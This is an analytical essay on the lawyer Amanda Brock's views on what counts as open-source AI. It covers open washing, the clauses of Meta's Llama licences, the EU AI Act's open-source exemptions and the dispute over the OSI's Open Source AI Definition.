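# Amanda Brock on what counts as open-source AI and on open washing

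## Amanda Brock, open-source licences and the parts of an AI system

Amanda Brock is a Scottish lawyer who specialises in open-source software, which is published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. She is chief executive of OpenUK, an organisation for the business of open technology in the United Kingdom. Until July 2023 she sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD) and approves licences against it. Since then she has been prominent in the argument over what "open source" means for artificial intelligence. Companies, most notably Meta, call AI models open source because people can download them, even where the licence restricts what people may do with them. The OSI objects to that usage, and in October 2024 it released a second definition for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition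 (OSAID). Brock thinks that Meta's label is wrong and that the OSI should not have written the new definition.

### A career in open-source licensing

Brock took law degrees in Glasgow, New York and London and practised as a solicitor for 25 years, mostly in-house. For five of those years she was General Counsel of Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, where she set up and ran the legal team. These details come from *Amanda Brock*, her 2022 statement as a candidate for the OSI board. She also co-founded a journal of open-source law and edited *Open Source Law, Policy and Practice* (2022), an Oxford University Press volume now in its second edition. Besides OpenUK, she runs its international sister company, OpenHQ, according to OpenUK's current biography of her, also titled *Amanda Brock*.

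She said she joined the OSI to guard the OSD. In her candidate statement she wrote that the definition had been challenged in operating systems, in cloud computing and most recently in technical standards, where businesses with patent royalties to protect wanted to adapt the meaning of open source to suit them. She did not mention AI, but she later raised a similar concern about it, that businesses which find the terms of open source inconvenient will change them and still call the result open source.

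The OSI's individual members elected Brock to its board. According to the Open Source Initiative's *2022 OSI Board Election Results* (2022), 164 people voted on nine candidates for two seats, and Brock tied for the most first preferences, with 37. Her term began on 1 April 2022 and was due to end on 31 March 2024, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board of Directors*. She resigned early, and the Open Source Initiative's minutes of 21 July 2023 (2023) record that the directors voted unanimously to accept her withdrawal and leave the seat empty until the next elections. The minutes don't include a reason for her resignation.

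She therefore served for a little under sixteen months, and the Open Source Initiative lists her as a former director who served from April 2022 to July 2023. Williams (2024) gives 21 months in *Why Open Source AI Has No Meaning*, an article for the technology news site The New Stack. That cannot be right if she resigned in July 2023, since it would put her on the board in October 2021, before the election. She left more than a year before the OSI released the OSAID, so she had no vote on it as a director.

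### What an open-source licence does

Copyright gives the author of a program control over who may copy, change or distribute it. This includes code on a public website, so a company that puts such code into a product without the author's permission will usually infringe the author's rights. Authors give this permission through a licence. An ordinary commercial licence gives it to one paying customer at a time, while an open-source licence gives it in advance to everybody, on the same terms. Open source therefore depends on copyright, a point that is central to Brock's book and uncomfortable for those in the free-software movement who hope that copyright in software will end.

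*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) explains the ten criteria that an open-source licence must meet. One is access to the source code, the text that programmers write. The licence must also let people modify the program and distribute the result, and it must give the same rights to everyone who later receives a copy. Authors can still require credit, insist that modified versions carry another name, or require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms, which is called copyleft.

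An author may not restrict who uses the program or what they use it for. Point 5 rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", which means kinds of use. A licence that reads "free for everyone except companies with more than a thousand staff" breaks point 5, and one that reads "not for use in a business" breaks point 6. A program under either licence is not open source, even if anyone can read its code. The OSI's main purpose with point 6 was to stop licences from excluding commercial users.

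Even well-meant restrictions disqualify a licence as open source. Brock told Williams that the open-source community had fought "tooth and nail" over attempts to limit commercial use or even to add ethical provisions, because the "free flow" of code is what lets people adopt it at scale. A modern product may contain hundreds of open-source components written by strangers. Because of points 5 and 6, its makers don't have to check each one for excluded customers or forbidden purposes.

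Governments get no exception either. The OSI's note on point 5 says that a licence may include a reminder of export-control law but may not make those controls part of its own terms. Brock reasons the same way in her signed introduction to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), where she addresses states that hope to gain an advantage from open-source AI. She accepts that users have to obey the law, but says that a publisher who writes geopolitical limits into the licence is no longer doing open source and is guilty of open washing.

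### Open washing

OpenUK defines "open washing" as wrongly describing code as open source when its owner shares it under a restricted licence. Bruce Perens, the OSI co-founder who created the original OSD, defines it more loosely as saying that something is open source when it is not. He gave this definition in *Avoid OSAID* (2025), an interview with him and Brock on the open-source news site FOSS Force. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for software, because whether code is open source depends almost entirely on its licence. They can differ for AI, where a developer might release a model under an unrestricted licence, keep its training data secret and call it open source. OpenUK's definition does not cover this case because the licence is unrestricted. Under Perens's definition, whether it is open washing depends on what a model needs to be open source.

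The incentive for open washing is mainly commercial. A company that publishes under a true open-source licence cannot bar its competitors from using the work. If it calls the work open source but restricts the licence, it gets the goodwill and can still keep competitors out. Brock sees a newer incentive in regulation. She told the technology news site ITPro, in *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, that regulators such as the EU now base exceptions in AI law on the term "open source". In her view, this makes mislabelling a problem for society and not only for programmers.

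Enforcement is weak. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) holds no trade mark on "open source", and OpenUK concludes that the OSI therefore has no legal basis for acting against misuse and that the community has to rely on calling offenders out. This is slightly too pessimistic as a general account of the law. The OSI has reported that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed a ruling that calling software open source when it lacks an open-source licence is false advertising. But a court hearing the same complaint about an AI model would first have to decide what the licence needs to cover, which depends on what the model consists of.

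### The parts of an AI system

To build a model, a developer first gathers training data, such as text or images, and cleans and filters it. The training code then runs the model on this data, measures the errors in its outputs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. It repeats this cycle many times, and the result is a large file of weights. Inference code, which the G7 digital ministers (2026) call deployment code in their glossary of AI terms, loads the weights and turns a user's input into an answer. Developers usually add documentation, including a technical report, test results, a "model card" describing what the model is for and a "data card" describing its training data.

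A developer can release any of these and withhold the rest. Many publish only the weights and enough code to run them, which makes the model open-weight. This is enough for many uses, because outsiders can write their own inference code and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Other developers have published the code but withheld the weights. Outsiders then need data and a lot of computing power to train an equivalent model, and few have the computing power for an advanced one.

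To change ordinary software, a programmer edits the source code, which a compiler then turns into a file that the machine can run. Point 2 of the OSD relies on this when it defines source code as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". *AI Openness* (2025), an OECD primer for policymakers, explains that AI has no single equivalent of source code. The term could mean the training code, the inference code or both. The weights are not source code, because source code consists of instructions and weights are the result of running a training process on data. The OECD therefore calls it misleading to describe weights as open source.

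The test in point 2 is which form people prefer to modify, and for an AI model that depends on the modification. Someone adapting a model to legal documents will fine-tune it, and for that the weights matter most. A developer removing a whole category of material from what the model learned would want the training data and the training code. Steve Pousty, a developer advocate whom Williams quotes, argued in a comment on the OSI's draft that the real source of a model is the data and the code together, and that nobody can build the weights without both. In his view, weights are like a compiled program. The comparison is partly right, since a process generates the weights and no one can read them line by line. But developers routinely modify weights directly, which programmers seldom do with compiled files.

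Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, told Williams that there is "technically no 'source'" in AI and called "open source AI" a bit of a misnomer that everyone now had to live with. Tracy Hinds, the OSI's chair, said in *The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024), another article for The New Stack, that the OSI considers the preferred form to be the weights, the code that trains the system, the code that processes the data, and the data itself "unless it's illegal to distribute", all together.

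### Licences, privacy and other people's rights

That last exception exists because licences fit some parts of an AI system much better than others. Code is easy to license because the developer usually owns it or has taken it from open-source projects, and standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 were made for it. Documentation is nearly as easy, since Creative Commons licences suit written material.

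Weights are harder to license. The OECD warns that source-code licences do not directly apply to them, and the Linux Foundation, a US body that hosts many large open-source projects, recommends open-data licences instead. Developers often use software licences anyway, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it put the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence. It is doubtful how far copyright protects weights, because no person writes the numbers in them, and a copyright licence can only give permission where copyright exists.

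Training data is the hardest part to license, because a developer can license only what it owns, and a large training set consists mostly of other people's work. Maffulli told Williams that it could be a mixture of private information, copyrighted material and plain facts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, publishes its weights, code and data, including a training set called the Pile. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, moved to have a collection of books called Books3 removed from the Pile. An open licence on the Pile would not have resolved the complaint, because the lab could not license rights that belonged to the authors and publishers. People whose medical details or forum posts end up in a training set may also have privacy rights over that information, whoever holds the copyright, and a copyright licence does not cover those rights.

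Brock, who trained as a lawyer, told Gall that data and software are "very different intellectual property" and that lawyers in the field had been warning people for decades not to mix the licences. In her interview with FOSS Force, she called the two inextricably linked in AI, but argued that each component still has its own rights and licensing needs.

### Brock's views and OpenUK's

When Brock stood for an individual-member seat on the OSI board in 2022, a voter asked whether she would use it to represent OpenUK. She replied that a director's role is to act in the best interest of the organisation whose board they sit on. In November 2024, a few weeks after the OSI released the OSAID, she told Gall that her views on the definition were her own and did not reflect OpenUK's.

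OpenUK takes its own positions through its board and its reports. For example, the board decided unanimously to support Meta's launch of Llama 2 as "open innovation", a label for technology that others may build on under restrictions. OpenUK and Brock, its chief executive, have since moved closer on how to judge openness in AI. In a report quoted in FOSS Force's *From Brussels to Bengaluru* (2025), OpenUK said it is more appropriate to look at the openness of software, models and data than to try to define open source AI. Brock had told Gall much the same a year earlier, speaking for herself. By July 2026 OpenUK was also writing that the OSAID "did not gain support", so her 2024 disclaimer is a poor guide to the organisation's current views. Her sharper remarks about the OSI in that interview are still hers alone.

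## Why Brock says Llama is not open source

Brock objects to the licence of Llama, Meta's family of large language models. Her test for open source is that anyone may use the technology for any purpose, so a single restriction on who may use it, or what for, disqualifies a licence. The test condenses points 5 and 6 of the OSD, the definition she told ITPro she prefers. Because the test does not depend on whether Meta publishes its training data, she can reject Meta's open-source label without first settling what the "source" of an AI model is.

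Her reason is practical. Restrictions, she told ITPro, interrupt the "free flow" at the heart of open-source licensing and create friction.

### The Llama licences, clause by clause

Much of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* resembles an open-source licence. It lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without paying royalties, and they own the modifications they make. Other clauses stop it from meeting the OSD.

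The best-known restriction is the user threshold. A company needs separate permission from Meta if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Fortune (2023) identified that month as June 2023. Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion". This shuts out a group of users, which point 5 forbids.

The clause tests user numbers once, at Llama 2's release date, so a company that first passed 700 million users in 2024 would keep its rights to Llama 2. It might not have the same rights to later versions, because Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* repeats the test with a new date. People often describe the clause as a cap that a growing company could hit, but the wording does not support this reading. OpenUK (2023) described it that way in its press release on the launch, as did Stefano Maffulli of the OSI in *Meta can call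 Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023), an opinion piece for the technology news site The Register. Maffulli said the clause would catch a start-up that grew as big as Google.

Another clause bans everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. That rules out a whole kind of use, contrary to point 6. It also blocks the common technique of training one model on text produced by another. OpenUK did not mention this ban in its 2023 release but listed it beside the user threshold in its July 2026 report. Meta dropped it from the Llama 3.1 licence and instead required developers who train a model on Llama's output to put "Llama" in the new model's name.

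The licence also binds users to an Acceptable Use Policy. Many of the uses it bans are already crimes, such as fraud and human trafficking. But it also rules out military work, controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure, under a general ban on activities that risk death or injury. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that some of these uses could do a lot of good. Nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove useful, and the Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence allowed those uses.

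Some of the bans are also vague. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit, asked in Vaughan-Nichols's article whether a mass email would count as spam, or critical writing as defamation. This matters because Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. The licence also makes compliance with trade law one of those terms, which the OSI's note on point 5 does not allow.

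Meta added a geographic restriction for Llama 4. The policy grants no rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. Those people and companies may still use finished products that contain the models. This restriction is the clearest breach of point 5 in the Llama terms.

Meta had already excluded Europeans from some Llama 3 models, and the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticised Meta for doing so "without explanation". But a Meta spokesperson had publicly blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Meta's reason makes no difference under Brock's test, which depends only on what a licence restricts.

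### OpenUK's support for Llama 2

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers. The model leaked in early 2023, and outside developers started building on it within weeks. When Meta launched Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the model open source.

OpenUK announced its support the same day, under the label "open innovation". Brock called the decision "a no-brainer" and said that Llama 2 was a first step towards opening AI. The release also said that the OSI had not approved the licence, that the licence would not meet the OSD, and that nobody should officially describe it as open source. Brock was still an OSI director on launch day, and the board accepted her resignation three days later.

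OpenUK said in a release that it was joining many organisations in a statement of support for Meta. Meta's published list of signatories includes investors, academics and executives, but neither Brock nor OpenUK, so the evidence for their support is OpenUK's own release. The statement endorses "an open innovation approach to AI" and does not use the words "open source", so its signatories were not agreeing with Zuckerberg's use of that term either.

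In its 2026 report, OpenUK describes its part more grandly, saying that it "partnered with Meta on the launch". Brock writes in the introduction that OpenUK was the only open tech organisation to support the release. That is true only if "open tech organisation" has a narrow meaning, because the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, signed Meta's statement.

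In 2023 Brock also played down the threshold of 700 million users. She took the number of internet users as 5.18 billion and calculated that the condition would affect only services used by more than 13.5% of them. This slightly understates the clause's reach, because the licence counts users across all the products of a company and its affiliates, not just one service. Even so, the clause excludes very few firms. Maffulli's examples were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Alibaba.

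The licence violates point 5 even though the restriction affects few companies, because point 5 has no exception for small groups. Stephen O'Grady, co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, said in Vaughan-Nichols's article, "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

The threshold can also affect small firms. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Llama 2 and wants to sell its work to Google. It can sell a finished product that contains the model, because the licence exempts anyone who receives Llama 2 as part of an "integrated end user product". But Google could not build on the fine-tuned model itself without Meta's permission. If Google bought the start-up, lawyers would have to work out whether the threshold now applied. An open-source licence does not raise these questions, which is what Brock means by free flow.

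It was largely consistent to back the release and reject the label. Whether a licence is open source depends on its terms, and a release can do good without meeting that standard. The OSI took much the same view, saying it was pleased that Meta was lowering barriers to powerful AI. It also asked Meta to correct the label, which OpenUK's statement did not do.

Brock's reassurance about the 13.5% is less consistent with her own test, under which the number of excluded firms is irrelevant. In its release, OpenUK also suggested that the Acceptable Use Policy might influence future regulation, but did not say that such a policy is itself a reason why a licence is not open source. The release was mildly worded, too. Brock said that the licence was "not an official 'open source software' one", which a reader could take to mean that it lacked a certificate, when it actually lacked freedoms that every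 open-source user has.

### Her later statements

Brock was still fairly gentle in 2024. In ITPro's *Just how open are the leading open source AI models?*, she called Llama 3 "not truly, 100% open source" and only "partially open", because users still had to deal with Meta once they reached a certain commercial scale. She welcomed the move towards openness, but said that people need to understand what is not open so that they can make informed decisions. She judged DBRX, a model from the data company Databricks, the same way because of its unapproved licence and separate use policy. Her test decides only whether the term "open source" applies, so a model she calls "partially open" still fails it.

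She became more critical in May 2025, after the Linux Foundation published a Meta-sponsored paper on the economic benefits of open-source AI. ITPro reported its finding that organisations using closed models could expect to spend about three and a half times as much on software as those using open-source ones. Meta's website presented the paper as evidence for "open source AI models, like Llama". Brock objected that neither Meta nor the paper acknowledged that Llama was not open source, "whatever definition you chose to use". She said it was hardly surprising that the OSI was accusing the Linux Foundation of supporting open washing, but she still called Meta's work on Llama a step in the right direction.

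The "whatever definition" claim holds for the main published definitions. Llama does not meet the OSD, and Fortune (2024) noted that it does not meet the OSI's updated definition either. The OSI also cites the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence denies users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. Llama would count as open source only under a looser usage, in which the term means roughly "available to download".

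Brock warned governments in July 2026 that geopolitical limits in a licence are open washing too, a view that follows from the same test. She did not mention Llama 4, but its EU clause is an example of a geographic limit. But under OpenUK's definition, open washing also requires the false label, so a government that shared a model only with its allies and did not call it open source would not be open washing.

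### Open washing and the EU AI Act

Brock calls open washing a societal problem because EU law now gives open-source AI special treatment. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, companies that offer general-purpose models normally have to meet a set of documentation duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three that it lifts for open-source models:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities;
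- giving documentation to companies that build on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 2(12) separately exempts many open-source AI systems from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices and transparency.

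A provider that wrongly claimed the model exemption could therefore withhold information that regulators and other companies are entitled to, which would harm even people who have never read a software licence. Brock's phrase "exceptions to liability" is too broad for this exemption, which removes paperwork duties but does not decide who pays when a model causes damage.

When Brock spoke in May 2025, it was unclear whether a licence like Llama's would qualify under the Act. The Act describes what a free and open-source licence must allow, but it does not name approved licences or require the OSI's approval. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, found it credible that Meta used the label partly because of the Act. He also cited O'Grady's objection that Meta had been misusing the term since at least 2017, long before the Act.

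Two months later, the European Commission answered the question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not admit licences with user thresholds. Their examples of disqualifying terms include a requirement to obtain an additional licence above a certain number of monthly active users, which closely matches Llama's clause. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

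The Commission is more lenient than Brock on ethical restrictions. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a licence may include reasonable, proportionate and non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses. A licence with a narrow safety policy and no other restrictions could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but fail the OSD.

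The guidelines reduce the risk of the regulatory harm that worried Brock, at least where the licence has a user threshold. There is also little evidence of harm to businesses. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro in 2024 that companies worried less about definitions than about running and maintaining the models. Brock's point about informed decisions is stronger. A developer who trusts the label may build a product on Llama without realising that Meta can withdraw the licence over a banned use.

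### Meta's defence and its newest models

In public, Meta has defended openness more than the label "open source", and its arguments could also hold for a model it called open-weight. Zuckerberg said at the Llama 2 launch that open source drives innovation because more developers can build with the technology. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued on BBC radio that outside scrutiny makes models safer and takes them out of the hands of a few big companies. Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice-president, told a Fortune conference in December 2024 that AI would progress only "if we go the open route".

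Meta tells developers that it offers a permissive licence with "certain restrictions to help ensure that the models are used responsibly". Responsible use could explain the Acceptable Use Policy, but not why only firms with more than 700 million users needed permission, or why nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve another company's model. Competition better explains both restrictions. Chandrasekaran said that Meta did not want its core competitors to use the models. The OSI disputes only Meta's description of the result as open source, not its wish to limit competitive use.

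Some of Meta's newest models are open and others are closed. Its first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenUK's July report described the models from Meta's new AI lab as closed "to date", but in August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. Those weights pass the test that Llama fails, because Apache 2.0 is an OSI-approved licence with no user threshold or use policy.

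In October Meta announced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the licence's restrictions. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy the model in products. Users must also accept a use policy and display the words "Built with Muse" on their products, and the conditions also apply to the model's output.

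This licence fails Brock's test as clearly as Llama's did, and its revenue limit probably affects far more companies than a threshold of 700 million users. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" rather than open source. The release is therefore not open washing by OpenUK's definition, even though its commercial terms are in some ways stricter than Llama 2's.

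## Her case against the Open Source AI Definition

Brock can reject Meta's label using the OSD alone. She thinks the OSI should have kept to the OSD, and that writing a second definition for AI weakened the first. But according to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer to what the "preferred form" in point 2 of the OSD was for an AI system.

### How the OSI wrote the definition

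The OSI began work on the definition in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions, while Brock was on its board. Early in 2023 it proposed a drafting process that would finish in 2025. Its partners all thought this too slow, according to the OSI's account. They worried that EU regulators would write a definition without consulting the community, and that "open source AI" would meanwhile become a generic term. The board set a deadline of October 2024.

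Public drafting of the definition began in October 2023. The following February, four groups of volunteers each took one system, such as Llama 2, and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. They rated weights and training code as required, but training datasets only as "maybe required". The OSI left the datasets out of its next draft to test whether a definition without them would still exclude models like Llama. It admits that it drew the line there arbitrarily.

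More drafts followed until August 2024, then a release candidate in early October, according to the timeline in the Open Source Initiative's *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source*. The Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 on 28 October.

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's text starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Llama already fails at this stage. A developer must then provide three things:

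- the weights and other parameters, under terms the OSI has approved;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Data information is a description of the training data. It covers where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and which data other people can download or buy, and where. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records. It cannot publish the records, but it can describe them in enough detail that another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients and train a comparable model. Outsiders still could not search the original records for errors or bias, or reproduce the first model exactly.

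The OSI's published answers are stricter than the definition. The OSI says there that developers must share any training data they legally can, and its chair, Tracy Hinds, has described the rule in much the same way. But the definition requires only the description and the lists, so a developer could arguably comply without publishing any data.

The same requirements apply to a release of weights alone. The Apache 2.0 licence on Meta's Muse Glimmer is enough to pass Brock's test, but Meta would also have to provide the training code and data information to meet the OSAID.

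### Whether AI is one thing to define

Brock told Gall that the OSI was defining a market, which will keep shifting. People once talked about "open source mobile" and "open source cloud", and she thinks it would have been "very inappropriate" to define either, because they were categories of products and services. Hinds replied that AI systems are a distinct kind of thing. People do not program them like software, and the systems rely on data but are not data either.

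The comparison with the cloud is only partly convincing. A cloud service is software running on someone else's computers, so the OSD could cover its code. A model also has weights, and the OSD does not specify what a developer must release with them. Brock came close to accepting this in September 2025, when she told FOSS Force that an "Open Model Definition" might be needed to fill the gap between software and data. Her dispute with the OSI is therefore partly about how broad a new definition should be.

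She pointed to small models, synthetic training data and AI agents as evidence that the market keeps shifting. None of these obviously makes the OSAID unworkable. A developer can describe synthetic data like any other data, and an agent is largely a model combined with ordinary software.

Her second objection is the lawyer's warning against mixing data and software licences. Matt Barker, a vice-president at the security company Venafi who otherwise welcomed the OSI's work, also found the combination confusing. Hinds gave the same answer as before.

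The OSAID's text is a better reply to Brock's objection. It sets separate conditions for code, weights and data information, and it does not put training data under a software licence. It allows copyleft terms that cover any combination of these elements, so a developer could tie them together, but it does not require this. Brock's objection works better against the OSAID's single verdict, because if a developer describes its data poorly, the weights cannot count as open source, however free their licence.

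### A definition that can change

Brock also objects that the OSAID is not fixed. She told Gall that a definition that will "constantly ebb and flow" is itself a risk for people writing laws, and that they will not adopt it. Hinds called version 1.0 "a workable standard" that the OSI would improve as it learned more about how people develop and reproduce AI systems.

Other directors said much the same at a public session the day after the release, according to *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024). Sayeed Choudhury called the definition stable but "not permanent". Pamela Chestek expected the principles to last and the implementation details to change.

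This is a problem for legislators, because a law that simply referred to the OSAID could change in meaning whenever the OSI revised the text. They could avoid this by citing a numbered version. The text may also have changed less than Brock feared. The OSI planned to consider revisions every quarter, but its report on 2025 mentions no new version.

Brock was right that governments would not simply adopt the definition. In May 2026, after a three-month partnership with the OSI, the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness (Open Source Initiative, 2026). They wrote that the meaning of open source AI "remains disputed". The EU's AI Act doesn't count as evidence, because the EU passed it before version 1.0 of the definition existed.

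But the G7's criteria for open source AI still broadly follow the OSAID, according to a summary that jomaris (2026) posted on the discussion site Hacker News. They are stricter on one point, allowing developers to withhold training data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible.

### Whether it was the OSI's job

Brock's broadest objection is to the OSI defining open-source AI at all. In ITPro's report on the release candidate, *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, she argued that the OSI exists to take care of open-source software and that looking after the OSD is enough work for one small organisation. She doubted that the community supported its new role as "the custodian of two definitions", and said the new definition was splitting that community. She had told Williams in September 2024 that a second definition risked confusing people about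 the first. In November she added that the project was dispersing resources.

Hinds answered that the OSI works on what its "community-elected board" tells it to. She said it had done much besides AI in the previous two years, such as running ClearlyDefined, a database of licence information, and joining the UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology. At the October session, she said people had demanded the definition. Her fellow director Gaël Blondelle called it a way to protect the OSD, which was losing ground as vendors applied the term "open source" to things that clearly were not.

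The accounts do not settle the argument about resources. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 annual report* puts spending on AI at $57,924, or 9.2% of programme costs. The true figure is probably higher, because another 60% went on policy and standards, which included work on AI law. Brock was complaining about 2023 and 2024, when the definition was drafted, and the report gives no such breakdown for those years. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also helped pay for the drafting, so some of the money would not otherwise have gone to software.

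There is better evidence for the split. Hinds said in October 2024 that the board had "felt that letdown" among legal and developer communities and needed to repair it. According to the annual report, the OSI was still spending money in 2025 to "rebuild structural trust" with its community. The elected board gave the OSI the authority to write the definition, but the members did not vote on it, as the critic Sam Johnston stressed in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024).

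Brock wrote on LinkedIn that most of the senior open-source engineers she had spoken to agreed with her, but many of the definition's critics oppose it for reasons other than hers.

### Critics who want the training data

Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that a system is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone. He also disliked the OSI's "one size fits all" approach and wanted it to define a spectrum, including a standard classification for models that are free to use. That would mean more AI work for the OSI, which Brock wanted to concentrate on software.

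The Free Software Foundation (FSF) also wants all the training data and the scripts that process it to be released. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy criticised the lack of a data requirement and planned to stand for the OSI board on a promise to repeal the definition. Brock also wants to get rid of the definition, but requiring open data would address much of Kuhn's criticism without addressing any of hers.

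The OSI replies that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because developers cannot legally share much of the data they train on. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, told Williams that open source would be left "in a corner, playing with toys" while large companies used far more powerful tools.

That niche has grown. Cassel cites a dataset of more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text from the French company Pleias, and language models from the research institute Ai2 whose training data is open. The OSI's argument is still strong for medicine. Even the FSF accepts that there can be moral reasons to withhold patient data, but it would still consider the resulting program non-free, though excusable to use.

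Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, is closer to Brock because he also thinks one definition was enough. But he considers training data to be source code and would apply the OSD to it directly. He told Cassel that the OSI should have published a procedure for doing so. Brock would use existing definitions only in the contexts they were written for, which rules out applying a software definition to data.

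A year later Perens raised another objection, about privacy, with FOSS Force. He argued that if an AI system remembers conversations, its users become open-source contributors, and most would rather keep their use private. The objection is weak if the memory is stored separately from the model, just as the letters a person writes in an open-source word processor are not part of the software. It is stronger if a developer trains the model on the conversations.

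### The "can of worms"

Perens had also warned in 2024 that a second definition would encourage others, perhaps "one per company". In September 2025 Brock said something like this was happening. She had seen a report, sponsored by Meta, with its own definitions of open-source AI and open-source software. She told FOSS Force that this "simply wouldn't be happening" if the OSAID had not opened "an unnecessary can of worms".

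Apparently in early 2025, before Brock made her remark, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) answered a similar charge. It wrote that Meta's open washing, and the OSI's response to it, "predate the OSAID entirely". It accused "a couple of individuals", whom it did not name, of mixing their criticism of the definition with Meta's misuse of the term, and said they were supporting open washing.

The dates support the OSI on Meta's use of the label "open source". The definition cannot have caused it, because Mark Zuckerberg called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, three months before public drafting of the OSAID began and fifteen months before version 1.0.

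But Brock's claim was about other people writing definitions after the OSAID came out. The dates fit that claim but don't show that the OSAID was the cause. Anyone writing a report on open source AI has to define the term, and would have had to even if the OSI had never addressed it. Companies also had a commercial reason to prefer a loose definition. The FSF was working on its own criteria by May 2024, before version 1.0 of the OSAID, although the OSI's drafts were already public by then.

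Brock's claim is more plausible for the definition of open-source software, because the OSD had served as that definition for more than 25 years and the report's authors had no obvious need for another. Even there, she would need evidence that they took the OSAID as a precedent. She did not name the report in the interview, but it may have been the Linux Foundation paper she criticised in May 2025.

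A better example comes from OpenUK's July 2026 report, which says that a group called the Open Weights Alliance responded to the OSAID with an Open Weights Definition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That definition guarantees only the freedoms to use and share a model, not to study or modify it. If OpenUK is right about the motive, the OSAID prompted at least one further definition. But the alliance presented its definition as a complement to open source, which is less harmful to the OSD than a company redefining open-source software.

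### How many people have adopted it

OpenUK counted 25 organisations and 170 individuals as endorsers in July 2026 and concluded that the definition "did not gain support". The figure for individuals fits the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* page, which has roughly 175 entries, including several duplicates. The OSI named 21 organisations at the launch, so if OpenUK's count is right, the number of organisations grew by only four in 21 months.

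OpenUK also says that many endorsers helped to create the definition, and eight of the 13 individuals on the launch list had indeed served in the OSI's working groups. Its further claim that developers are largely absent is true of the biggest companies. Staff from Google and Meta joined the working groups, but neither company endorsed the definition at launch. Some companies told the OSI that the drafting had moved too fast for them to agree an official position, so those that didn't endorse the definition did not necessarily oppose it. Smaller developers did endorse it, including EleutherAI and LLM360, which together made three of the five models that OpenUK counts as validated.

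Those five are Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. The number matches the OSI's, but it is a poor measure of uptake. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems against drafts of the definition, mostly in May 2024, and most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documentation. The OSI says the results are "not certifications of any kind" and that it will not review individual systems in future, so the list will stay at five however many later models comply. But the volunteers' trouble finding documentation suggests that outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a model meets the definition.

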